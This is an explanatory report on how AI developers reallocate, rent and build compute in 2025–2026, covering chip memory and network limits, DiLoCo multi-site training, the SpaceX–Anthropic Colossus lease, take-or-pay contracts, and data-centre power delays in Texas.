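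Meta turned towards frontier AI in 2025, when it set up Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI's median estimates of the compute Meta devoted to frontier AI rose by about 750,000 H100e that year. Some of this capacity may have come from Meta's recommender systems, but new chips could have supplied all of it. Meta owned around 2.25 million H100e at the end of 2025. If its fleet tripled that year, as the world's did, it gained about 1.5 million H100e, twice the estimated increase for frontier AI. No public record gives a date for any transfer between the two uses.

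In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Elon Musk wrote that SpaceXAI had already moved its training from its Colossus 1 data centre to Colossus 2 before he agreed to lease the older site to Anthropic. Tom's Hardware cites an investment report that also says the core training work had moved. The move itself may have been quick, but the company could do it because it had just built a larger site, which took much longer.

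OpenAI's closure of Sora, its video generator, is the clearest case of a company dropping one product in favor of others. In spring 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut Sora down, partly to free compute for coding tools and business products, for which demand was growing fast. Its programming interface handled 6 billion tokens per minute in October 2025 and 15 billion at the end of March. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, said the company had to choose which projects to shelve because it lacked the compute for them.

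OpenAI set 26 April as the closing date for the Sora app and website, and September for the API that other companies' software used. The five months in between gave those companies time to find a replacement. OpenAI would need far less time to stop one model and load another. It could also free chips gradually as people stopped using Sora, so it may have moved most of the chips to other work well before September. OpenAI has not said how many chips Sora used.

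In March 2025, OpenAI took the extra compute for its image generator from research. Internal research can stop at short notice because no outside customer depends on it. This is a reason to expect that moving compute from research to customers is generally easier than moving it the other way.

A company can also free compute by tightening usage limits, which can take effect immediately. Each customer gets less, so the company doesn't have to close a product or load another model. Anthropic tightened and loosened its limits several times in 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth that year but was on course for 80-fold, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. Outages became frequent from mid-February, and in late March Anthropic changed its per-session limits on Claude use.

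Anthropic relaxed its usage limits once it found more chips. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude*, the company announced the lease of Colossus 1 in May and said it would double the five-hour limits for its coding tool within a month. It also dropped the tighter limits that some subscribers faced at busy times. Customers in the lowest tier of the API could send Claude's largest models 500,000 tokens a minute, up from 30,000, and those in the highest tier 10 million, up from 2 million.

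At least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, so most of its compute was being used for other work while it restricted paying customers. Some of that compute may have been unsuitable for serving Claude, and the half-year average could hide a temporary shift towards customers in March or April. Still, Anthropic most likely chose to protect its research, even though that meant outages and lost sales.

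## Limits set by chips, memory and networks

A scheduler can reassign a chip to a new team in minutes, but the chip may perform poorly on that team's work. Fungibility is the degree to which capacity built for one task performs as well on another. It depends on memory, software and networks, none of which affects a chip's rating in H100-equivalents.

### Memory size and memory speed

A model can run only on a set of chips with enough combined memory to hold its parameters. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each needs 2 terabytes, the memory of 25 H100s, so in practice it takes four eight-chip servers. H200s have more memory, so two eight-chip servers are enough. One copy therefore occupies 32 H100e when it runs on H100s and 16 H100e when it runs on H200s.

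The developer could also put the model on 32 H200s. That would leave about 2.5 terabytes for the text of users' conversations, compared with 0.56 terabytes on the H100s, so the same number of chips could serve far more people at once.

Training a model takes more memory than serving it. A common set-up stores about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips also hold the gradients (proposed corrections to the parameters), running averages of those corrections and a more precise copy of the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, that comes to 16 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 200 H100s before any working space is counted, so the 32 chips that serve the model to customers could not train it by themselves.

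A chip with slower arithmetic can outperform one with faster arithmetic if its memory is faster. Nvidia's H20 does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it counts as 0.15 H100e, but it reads its memory at 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. When memory speed is the limit, as it is when serving a single user, an H20 can be up to 19% faster than an H100. In a training run limited by arithmetic, it is about a seventh as fast.

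Designers of inference chips deliberately make a similar trade-off. They can put more of the budget into memory and low-precision arithmetic, and less into 16-bit speed and the links between servers. Developers can easily switch such a chip between tasks that run a finished model, which include both of Microsoft's planned uses for its Maia 200. Switching an inference chip to training would be much harder, and with some designs pointless.

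### Moving software between Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium

Developers adapt a model's software to each type of chip. The heaviest calculations use short routines called kernels, which engineers tune to one chip's memory and arithmetic units. Nvidia's kernels run on its own platform, CUDA, while Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium have their own compilers, which translate a model into instructions for the chip.

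To move a model to a different type of chip, engineers first get it to compile with the new compiler, then rewrite any slow kernels. They also have to divide the model differently, because a TPU slice and an Nvidia rack connect different numbers of chips in different ways. Finally, they check the model's outputs, since chips round numbers differently and small errors can build up over a long text or training run.

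Anthropic has built software that assigns work among Trainium, TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. According to Forlini, this lowers Anthropic's costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. Forlini's account draws on a prospectus meant to attract investors, and it doesn't cover how long it takes to move work between chips or how much performance is lost. But the software took Anthropic years to build, so a developer that has only used Nvidia chips can't respond to a rival by switching to rented TPUs within a month.

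A chip that fewer companies can use is also harder to lease to someone else. In October 2026, four financial companies agreed to fund a $63 billion purchase of Broadcom chips and networking equipment for lease to Anthropic. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA said the TPUs Broadcom produces carry a higher re-leasing risk than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer users can run their software on them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom will cover the difference.

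The guarantee suggests that the lenders share KBRA's worry, but it is weak evidence that they treat TPUs differently from Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also supports the financing of some large customers, and any lender would want protection on a deal of this size. Google and Anthropic also have very large demand for TPUs, so someone would probably use the chips as long as either company was still expanding.

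### Networks within a rack, across a building and between sites

A large training run splits its work at several levels, and each level produces a different kind of traffic.

| Level | Typical capacity | What a training run sends over it |
|---|---|---|
| Within a server or rack | 450 gigabytes a second for each H100 | Partial results, many times in every step |
| Across a building | 50 gigabytes a second for each H100 | Gradients, once in every step |
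| Between sites | One connection that all the chips share | Gradients, if the run uses both sites |

Within a rack, each chip holds part of the model's weight matrices. No chip can finish a multiplication alone, so the chips repeatedly combine their partial results as data passes through the model, and only the fastest links can keep up.

Many such groups across the building each hold a full copy of the model and work on different text. At the end of each step they average their gradients, so that all copies get the same parameter update. A run too large for one building must also include copies at other sites in that average, and it then depends on all three levels.

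Inference needs much less networking. A copy of the model that fits in a rack does not have to exchange data with other copies. Small experiments also fit inside a rack or part of a building.

Reinforcement learning falls in between. Copies of the model produce large numbers of answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training chips update the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Producing the answers is ordinary inference, so the copies can run anywhere, as long as they send back their text and regularly receive the updated parameters.

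### A trillion parameters over one link

Suppose a developer trains the trillion-parameter model at two equal sites joined by a link that carries 1 terabit a second in each direction. That is only as much as the building-level links of two and a half H100s. After every step, each site sends the other its gradients:

10¹² parameters × 2 bytes × 8 bits = 16 terabits

The transfer takes 16 seconds. If a step takes 10 seconds of computing and the chips sit idle during the transfer, they work for 10 seconds out of every 26, or 38% of the time. Adding the second site would then slow the run to 77% of the speed of one site alone.

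A faster link is one remedy. Forty connections of 400 gigabits a second would carry the gradients in one second, and the chips would be computing 91% of the time. Storing each gradient in one byte instead of two would halve the amount of data to transfer.

If the sites exchange data only every hundredth step, communication time falls to an average of 0.16 seconds per step, and the chips work for 1,000 of every 1,016 seconds, or 98% of the time. But the two copies of the model diverge during those hundred steps, which may make the finished model worse.

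The same link has more than enough capacity for reinforcement learning. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each, at four bytes a token, come to 40 gigabytes, which take a third of a second to send. Sending the updated parameters in the other direction takes 16 seconds, but the copies of the model at the distant site can keep producing answers with slightly old parameters while they wait.

### Training at several sites: DiLoCo and its successors

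DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and others described in 2024, is designed for rare exchanges. Each of *M* groups of chips trains its own copy of the model on different data for *H* steps. The system then works out how far each copy has moved from the last shared version and averages these movements:

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ (*θ*shared − *θ*ₘ)

Here *θ*shared stands for the last shared parameters and *θ*ₘ for those of group *m*. The system treats Δ as if it were a gradient and adds momentum, so part of each earlier change carries over into the next. This gives clearly better models than simply adopting the average.

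The original method cuts total traffic by a factor of *H*, but the whole model still has to cross the link at once at each exchange. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different steps. With 100 fragments, the traffic in the example above becomes a steady 0.16 terabits per step. Training also continues while a fragment is being sent.

Every group still had to wait for the slowest one. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. In their version, a separate program on ordinary processors collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, merges them with more weight on groups that have processed more text, and sends back the result. A group that breaks down catches up later.

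The team, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, compared this with conventional training, using a model with 5 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. In some runs they simulated the failures of a cluster with 1.2 million chips, assuming that each chip fails about once a year, so that one fails every 26 seconds on average. The scores are averages over seven text tests and seven image tests.

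| | Conventional training | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Text score, no failures | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| Image score, no failures | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Text score, simulated failures | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Image score, simulated failures | 59.4 | 58.6 |
| Cluster time spent on useful work, simulated failures | 58% | 88% |

The scores hardly differed, although the new method used roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth. It also matched conventional training on a 9-billion-parameter model and on two models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

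In another experiment relevant to reallocation, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four groups of chips and added more groups for part of the run, to imitate chips that customers don't need at night. The total amount of computing stayed the same. With four extra groups, the team's method took 25% less time, while conventional training took 2% longer because of the overhead of bringing in the new chips. With twelve extra groups, the team's method saved 38% and conventional training saved 20%. Running half the work at normal speed and half at four times that speed would save 37.5%, so the team's method lost almost nothing. Real idle chips would be less predictable, but the result still weakens the usual rule that a large run needs all its chips together for weeks.

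Mixing two types of TPU also worked, with careful timing. When groups of chips had to wait for each other, they spent 84% of their time on useful work. Without waiting, this rose to 100%, but the text score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 and the image score from 37.6 to 25.7. Having the merging program wait briefly for groups that were nearly ready kept the figure at 100% and raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0.

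These experiments were small. The team used on the order of a thousand real chips and simulated the larger clusters. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the 5-billion-parameter run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, and Grok 4's training took some 17,000 times as much. Douillard and colleagues find that their method performs better relative to conventional training as models grow, but they tested no dense model above 9 billion parameters. Nobody outside a frontier developer can say whether the trend holds at a trillion parameters.

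Developers train large models across several sites, though they publish little about it. Google said in 2023 that it had trained the first Gemini Ultra across several data centres, and OpenAI said the same of GPT-4.5 in 2025. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), analysts at SemiAnalysis, call Google the "master of multi-datacenter-training". Google had spent years planning its sites and the connections between them. A company that wants to join two existing sites at short notice is at a disadvantage, as SpaceX apparently found.

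### Colossus 1 as a test case

After SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026, a technical explanation soon spread that the site's mix of chips made it bad for training Grok but suitable for inference. *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, from Tom's Hardware, is the best-known version and relies on a report by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities. According to the bank, the site had about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, which are Blackwell chips. In a training run, the faster Blackwells complete their part of each step early and sit idle until the older chips finish.

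Mixing faster and slower chips can waste some of the faster chips' capacity, but simple arithmetic suggests that the loss at Colossus 1 was moderate. Musk gave a total of 230,000 chips, including 30,000 Blackwell GB200s, in a post quoted in TweakTown's *Elon Musk: 230K AI GPUs train Grok at Colossus 1*. At 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e) per Blackwell, his figures come to 276,000 H100e, which matches the estimate in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). If every chip got the same amount of work, each Blackwell would do no more than an H100, and the site would perform like 230,000 H100s, a loss of 17%. Engineers could recover some of that loss by giving the Blackwells more work.

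An internal xAI memo put utilisation at 11% across the company's whole fleet of around 500,000 GPUs, according to The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*. Tom's Hardware wrongly applies this figure to Colossus 1, and also blames the mixture for leaving 89% of the cluster's computing power unused. The figure measures how much of the chips' peak arithmetic goes into the model's own calculations. It is low when chips are busy reading memory, and also when researchers pause between experiments to study their results.

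xAI's 11% utilisation rate was still low, since a researcher at a rival said that most competitors struggle to pass 40%. If a fleet that would otherwise reach 40% lost 17% of that to mismatched chips, it would still reach 33%, so something else must explain most of the gap. Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, points to xAI's poorly optimised software, which would have affected training on any chip.

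Colossus 1 was used to train Grok, so the Tom's Hardware headline saying it "couldn't be used to train Grok" is wrong if taken literally. Musk posted that all 230,000 chips were in operation for training Grok and that cloud companies handled inference. In September 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues still described the site as the largest working cluster, excluding Google, that could act as a single machine.

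Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that SpaceX had run into delays when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, and that ageing network equipment had made the delays worse (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). A fuller account by 卜, *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释*, adds that SpaceX had wanted to train its most advanced models on all three campuses together. Both accounts retell the same Bloomberg report, so they don't count as separate evidence. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and SpaceX didn't respond to its request for comment.

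Light in a fibre covers 10 miles in about 0.08 milliseconds, which is negligible in a training step that lasts seconds, so distance alone can't have been the obstacle. SpaceX more likely had too little bandwidth between the campuses, or network equipment and software that handled the traffic badly. Either problem would fit the worked example above, in which a weak link makes two sites slower than one.

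Musk's explanation was that SpaceXAI no longer needed the older site for training. SpaceX's share prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, confirms that Grok 5 was in training at Colossus 2. Anthropic also rents part of Colossus 2, which is some of SpaceX's best hardware, so the older site's defects can't be the whole explanation.

The evidence makes it likely that Colossus 1 was hard to join to a larger training run, and plausible that its mix of chips added to the difficulty. No published measurement shows how much slower Colossus 1 trained than a uniform cluster would have. The evidence is stronger for the second half of the claim, that the site suits inference. H100 servers and Blackwell racks can each run their own copies of Claude without waiting for each other, and Anthropic directly linked the new capacity to higher usage limits.

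Uniform new hardware also has problems at first. When the 72-chip Blackwell racks were new, SemiAnalysis reported that even the most advanced operators could not yet complete very large training runs on them, because the software was immature and the racks were unreliable. Grok 5's training at Colossus 2 suggests that this has changed, since Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists only Blackwell chips there. A chip can therefore become more useful for training during its first year or two even though its rating stays the same.

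### Which movements are easy and which are hard

| Movement | Difficulty | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| From training to serving customers | Easy | Room for the model in a server or rack |
| From serving customers to small experiments | Easy on general-purpose chips | Enough free chips in one place for each experiment |
| From serving customers to producing reinforcement-learning data | Easy, even across sites | Regular delivery of new parameters |
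| Between generations of one designer's chips | Moderate | Separate groups, or software that balances their speeds |
| Between Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium | Slow the first time, much easier afterwards | Finished and tested software for both |
| From many inference sites to one large training run | Hard | Fast links between sites, or a method such as DiLoCo that works at full scale |
| From inference-only chips to training | Hard or pointless | The chip's precision, memory and links |

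Switching a cluster from training to inference is easier than the reverse. A cluster built for training has more than the chips and networks that inference needs, so it can switch to serving customers with little loss. An inference fleet of the same rated size may be spread over dozens of sites, and rescheduling its work can't turn it into a training cluster. In the earlier two-developer model, the usefulness *u* of such a fleet could be close to 1 for producing reinforcement-learning data. For a conventional training run across two sites with the 1-terabit link, *u* would be 0.38, so low that the developer would do better without the second site.

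The harder reallocations of compute become easier only if developers prepare in advance, for example by laying fibre between sites or porting a model to a second kind of chip. Reinforcement learning is the main exception, because a developer can produce and score answers on chips that were serving customers the day before. The more of a model's development consists of this work, the more of it the developer can run on those chips.

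## Renting and building additional capacity

A developer that can't free enough of its own chips has to rent someone else's or have new ones installed. Anthropic did both in 2026. It had about 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, according to OpenAI's memo to investors. The Indian Express reported that two people with knowledge of Anthropic's plans expected it to have more than 3.5 GW in 2026 and to aim for twice that in 2027. Its fastest increase in capacity came from a competitor that already had a large site running.

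### The SpaceX-Anthropic agreement

In late March 2026 Tom Brown, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of compute, visited Elon Musk at xAI's offices near Los Angeles to negotiate a rental, as Hindustan Times reports. On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1. It expected more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month", according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using the site by 1 June, less than four weeks after the announcement and about ten weeks after Brown's visit, so the negotiation probably took longer than the handover. It helped that SpaceX had already moved its main training work elsewhere, after the trouble linking its campuses that Constantin described.

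Anthropic originally agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Under the terms in the final June prospectus, the deal covered about 325,000 GPUs in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and neither side could give notice during the first three months.

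The agreement then grew quickly. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a newsletter by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), compares SpaceX's June terms with those Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus on 26 October.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full delivery | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Most that Anthropic could pay over the whole term | $43.75–46.25 billion | $120.5 billion |
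| First date for giving notice | about August 2026 | January and March 2027, under separate agreements |
| Earliest end | early November 2026 | April to June 2027 |

The earliest exit dates in 2027 depend on which days in January and March the fixed periods expire. Cape Fear Advisors put the two exits at early April and the end of May, while Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) puts them at the end of April and the end of June.

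Most of the $120.5 billion is therefore optional. Anthropic expects to have all the capacity in December 2026. Seven months at the full rate, from December through June, would cost about $22 billion. The firm commitment from December on is somewhat smaller because one of the agreements can end earlier. Under the June terms, Anthropic had been committed to only about six months, costing no more than $7.5 billion.

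In May, Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease and wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". A few days later SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, that it could easily give the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models if Anthropic left. SpaceX had a reason to play down the effect of losing Anthropic, because it was arguing that it didn't depend on the contract and so didn't have to publish it. But the claim is plausible because AI chips are so scarce. By October SpaceX had accepted a longer fixed period, which protects it from losing its largest customer, and Anthropic from losing the chips, before spring 2027.

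Payments appear to have risen as SpaceX delivered more. One unnamed customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, or about $1.68 billion a month. Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified that customer as Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. At the full rate, payments would total $9.3 billion a quarter, well above the $5.6 billion that Infobae reports Anthropic spent on all its compute in the second quarter of 2026.

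Anthropic amended its prospectus on 10 November without changing these terms. According to an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts, which circulated on X the next day, the SpaceX contract would not continue beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back, but that he expected the opposite. A week later he said at a conference that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 GW, as IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports. That is almost six times the 1.7 GW that SpaceX had at the end of September. Anthropic has announced no such order, and Musk has an interest in making demand for his data centres look strong. Neither side can give notice before January.

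Renting compute can take months when the owner still has to install the chips, as in Google's contract with SpaceX. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, SpaceX disclosed the contract on 5 June and had until 30 September, almost four months later, to deliver 110,000 GPUs. Google could cancel or take fewer chips before that deadline. It agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, but either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice after 2026.

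Google also pays more for each unit of compute. The 325,000 GPUs in Anthropic's June contract come to roughly 520,000 H100e, so Anthropic originally paid about $3.30 per H100e-hour, compared with about $4.50 for Google. Google may pay more partly because the chips it rents are newer and have more memory than their H100e rating implies, and partly because of the shortage. If Anthropic paid Google's rate for the capacity it added between June and October, the extra $1.85 billion a month would rent about 560,000 H100e, twice the capacity of Colossus 1.

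### Few other chips to rent

Anthropic also asked Meta for chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke by phone with Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and Meta debated the request but decided against it for the time being, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a *Wall Street Journal* article that Hindustan Times republished. They didn't give Meta's reasons. Meta could use the same chips for its own laboratory and recommender systems, whereas SpaceX described its deal as a way to earn money from unused capacity. But SpaceX acknowledged that the rental made its operations more complex because it must now balance its customer's needs against its own needs for its Grok models, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*.

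The same *Wall Street Journal* article cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the hourly price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose by 60% in a year. The H100 dates from 2022, and its rent would normally fall as faster chips arrive. The rise suggests that customers who can't get new chips are competing for old ones.

The terms have become harder too, especially for start-ups. A small company could once rent a cluster from Amazon without a multi-year commitment or a huge advance payment. Cloud companies now ask for multi-year contracts, often with as much as 30% of the price upfront, and sometimes want a guarantor who will pay if the start-up can't. At a hypothetical price of $3 an hour per GPU, renting 1,000 H100s for three years would cost about $79 million, and a 30% deposit would be about $24 million.

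Small and short rentals are hard to find at any price. One start-up backed by the investment firm Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run and found no suitable contract. In response, Y Combinator opened a shared cluster for its companies in July. Other investors reserve clusters themselves or guarantee their start-ups' contracts. San Francisco Compute, which inspects data centres and rents out their capacity, has searched as far away as rural America and Manila. One site that had seemed promising appeared to be in a converted chicken coop.

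Companies that sign contracts for computing capacity don't always get it. Arcee, a start-up that develops open-weight models, had a deal with one partner for money and computing capacity, but it collapsed when the partner's data centre fell behind schedule. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that many announced projects are later cancelled or turn out much smaller than planned. To protect themselves, some companies sign up for more capacity than they need, which makes the shortage worse. A few later find less demand for their products than they expected and try to resell the surplus.

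Anthropic has had better results with neoclouds and former cryptocurrency miners. The Indian Express reports that Amazon and Microsoft have long waiting lists, while these smaller companies already have land and power and can bring capacity online sooner. Anthropic's contracts include $50 billion with the neocloud Fluidstack and $41.3 billion with Lambda. The former miners TeraWulf and Hut 8 are building data centres for Anthropic.

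### Contracts that charge for unused chips

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX has a 90-day exit, which is unusual among its large contracts. Most of the others are take-or-pay, which means the customer pays for the capacity it uses or a set minimum, whichever is larger.

Anthropic's contract with Amazon requires it to pay at least $110 billion for cloud services through April 2036, even if it uses less. Anthropic can't cancel unless Amazon commits a serious breach, according to Mint's *Explained*.

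Reuters saw a confidential version of Anthropic's prospectus in September. The figures below come from the Reuters report, which CNA published as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Early exit for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, equipment leases | about $161.2 billion | not reported | only after a default |
| Google | at least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | must pay any shortfall |
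| Amazon | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | must pay any shortfall |
| SpaceX | up to $84.5 billion | through 2029 | mostly on 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | only after a serious breach by Microsoft |
| AMD | more than $20 billion | not reported | not reported |

The amounts add up to about $518 billion. Anthropic described about 80% of the total as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, which matches the combined share of Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The commitments have since grown to about $900.9 billion, according to Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November. By November they included $121.3 billion for Google and $44.9 billion for Microsoft.

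Take-or-pay contracts commit the tenant to a minimum payment but generally let it decide how to use the chips. Until the tenant's usage reaches that minimum, additional chip-hours add nothing to what it owes. If customer demand fell, Anthropic would therefore have little reason to leave the chips idle. It could assign them to researchers, or cut its prices and serve more people.

Reducing capacity is much harder than adding it. Once Anthropic's use of Amazon's or Google's capacity fell below the contract's minimum, using less would save nothing. Anthropic could try to renegotiate, or to resell the capacity if the contract allowed that. Dropping the SpaceX capacity would be simpler. With 90 days' notice, Anthropic could save $3.1 billion a month from mid-2027, but the chips it gave up might be more useful than some of those it kept.

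Long commitments also require developers to forecast demand. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Amodei said in December 2025 that the range of possible demand was so wide that it was hard to avoid a mistake. A wrong forecast is more dangerous for a small company. Noah Shinn, who runs Instinct, a start-up with a popular AI assistant, has wondered whether to buy compute now to serve 100 million future users. If those users never came, the contracts could ruin the company.

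Suppliers accept some of this risk. Amazon has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in stages, as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. Google may provide $20 billion and Broadcom $42 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Broadcom's financing consists of convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares, which Anthropic can use to cover its lease payments. The notes carry 9% interest, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, UA.News reports. A drop in Anthropic's revenue could therefore raise the cost of financing its leases when it has less money to pay for them.

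### From an empty site to running chips

Building takes longer than renting because several slow steps have to finish before any chip can run. The owner needs a site with permits, and then electricity from the grid or from its own generators. The site also needs transformers and switchgear to deliver that electricity at the right voltage, and cooling to remove the heat. Meanwhile, the owner orders chips, which go through several manufacturing steps, and installs them once everything else is ready.

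Since many of these steps run in parallel, the slowest one sets the date. As a rough formula:

time to first use = max(building, power, chips) + installation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the building takes 10 months, the chips 12 and a grid connection 30, and that installation then takes 2. The site starts work after 32 months. If the owner gets generators in 14 months instead of waiting for the grid, it starts after 16. Getting the chips six months earlier makes no difference in either case, because they sit in a warehouse until the site has power.

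Large projects open in stages, so some capacity is available before the whole site is finished. Epoch AI dates the start of construction at Colossus 1 to 24 April 2024. The site had 25,000 H100e running by 11 August and 100,000 by 2 September, 131 days after work began. Few projects are likely to match that pace, because xAI converted a former Electrolux factory instead of putting up a new building.

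A shortage of power or cooling can idle chips that are already installed. Epoch AI estimates that the working capacity of Colossus 1 fell from 276,000 to 209,000 H100 equivalents in September 2025, while xAI was removing air-cooled chillers and adding cooling towers. A new substation looked finished in satellite images but was not yet connected to the building. The estimate returned to 276,000 in November. Epoch AI infers capacity partly from the cooling equipment visible from above, so the real drop may have been smaller.

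**Chips, memory and packaging.** An AI chip isn't complete until a packaging plant has joined the processor to its stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a shortage of processors, memory or packaging capacity holds up the same shipment. Anthropic's purchases give a rough idea of the total wait. The Broadcom equipment in its $63 billion financing deal of October 2026 will arrive from 2027 onwards. Tom's Hardware gives a figure of 12 to 18 months for Anthropic's compute purchases, which is a better guide to how far ahead a large buyer plans. However, that figure covers data centres as well as chips and doesn't show which step is slowest.

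Epoch AI's model includes a delay of about six weeks to six months between a chip's sale and its first useful work. Installation can take only weeks, as it did at CoreWeave, so much of the longer delays is probably due to sites that aren't ready.

Anthropic shortened its wait for generators by taking over another company's order. In September 2026 it agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas generators that OnePWR, a Texas power supplier, had ordered from Caterpillar about two years earlier. OnePWR needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic had originally planned to buy electricity from OnePWR but took over the order instead, according to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). The *Financial Times* had this from one person, and neither company commented.

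The order shows that a developer with cash can skip part of the queue for generators. It doesn't prove that Caterpillar needs two years to make one, since OnePWR's lack of money may have caused some of the delay. At the Blackwell figures used earlier, 1.7 GW could run about 2 million H100e before Anthropic sets aside capacity for cooling and spare generators. The remainder could probably still power a fleet about the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025.

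The generators also cost little compared with what they power. They cost $2 billion per gigawatt, while Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 cost $12.9 billion for 0.34 GW, or $38 billion per gigawatt. At SpaceX's rents, a gigawatt of working chips brings in roughly $2 billion to $4 billion a month. Starting a site a month earlier could therefore cover the price of its generators, although the rent also has to pay for the chips and the building. Even expensive or inefficient generators can make sense if they let a developer start sooner.

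Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas generation dedicated to data centres. It estimates that about 25% of the power for Anthropic's known sites, or 2.5 GW, will come from on-site gas plants, mostly simple turbines and engines that are less efficient than a modern power station. Anthropic had contracted about 15 GW of compute by October, but only 5.9 to 9.6 GW was for specific sites. The rest had no published location, so its power supply is hard to assess.

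TeraWulf, which is building a data centre for Anthropic in upstate New York, had to compete for electricians with the owners of the Buffalo Bills' stadium, according to The Indian Express. TeraWulf and Anthropic asked the local union for the names of electricians willing to travel, which made the project more expensive. Anthropic has also hired construction specialists and buys cooling equipment in advance so that its partners can install chips sooner.

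### The pause in Texas

A data centre that uses grid power needs permission to connect, and in Texas that process stopped for months in 2026. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking a connection. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, responded by delaying Batch Zero, its first joint study of large new power users. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT had about 474 GW of requests in its queue. The highest demand the Texas grid has served is a little over 90 GW.

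ERCOT also stopped giving the final approval that lets a finished data centre or cryptocurrency mine of 75 MW or more start drawing power, so a company could have its building and chips ready but be unable to use them.

On 21 September Abbott extended the freeze to environmental permits. That affected developers who planned to avoid the grid by using gas generators, which need air pollution permits. For almost two months, new projects had trouble getting power from either the grid or their own generators, although environmental groups noticed that the agency was still clearing some construction permits, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Permitting resumed in mid-November, and SpaceX was among the first to benefit, receiving an air permit for a planned $24 billion data centre at Starbase.

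The grid pause seems to have continued. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* describes the audit as complete, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no notice by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its own pause. ERCOT's reports were due on 10 December, and the state's utility regulators planned to discuss them a week later. More delay could follow in January, when Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate moratorium on data centres, becomes governor.

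The shortage of grid capacity is smaller than the queue suggests. Developers often apply in several places and build in only one, and the chair of the utility commission said in June that much of the load would never come to Texas. In September ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects with 66.4 GW in its top category, put another 127.9 GW in a lower one and excluded 302.2 GW from the study. If developers built every project in the top category and ran them all at full power, the state's record demand would still rise by about 70%.

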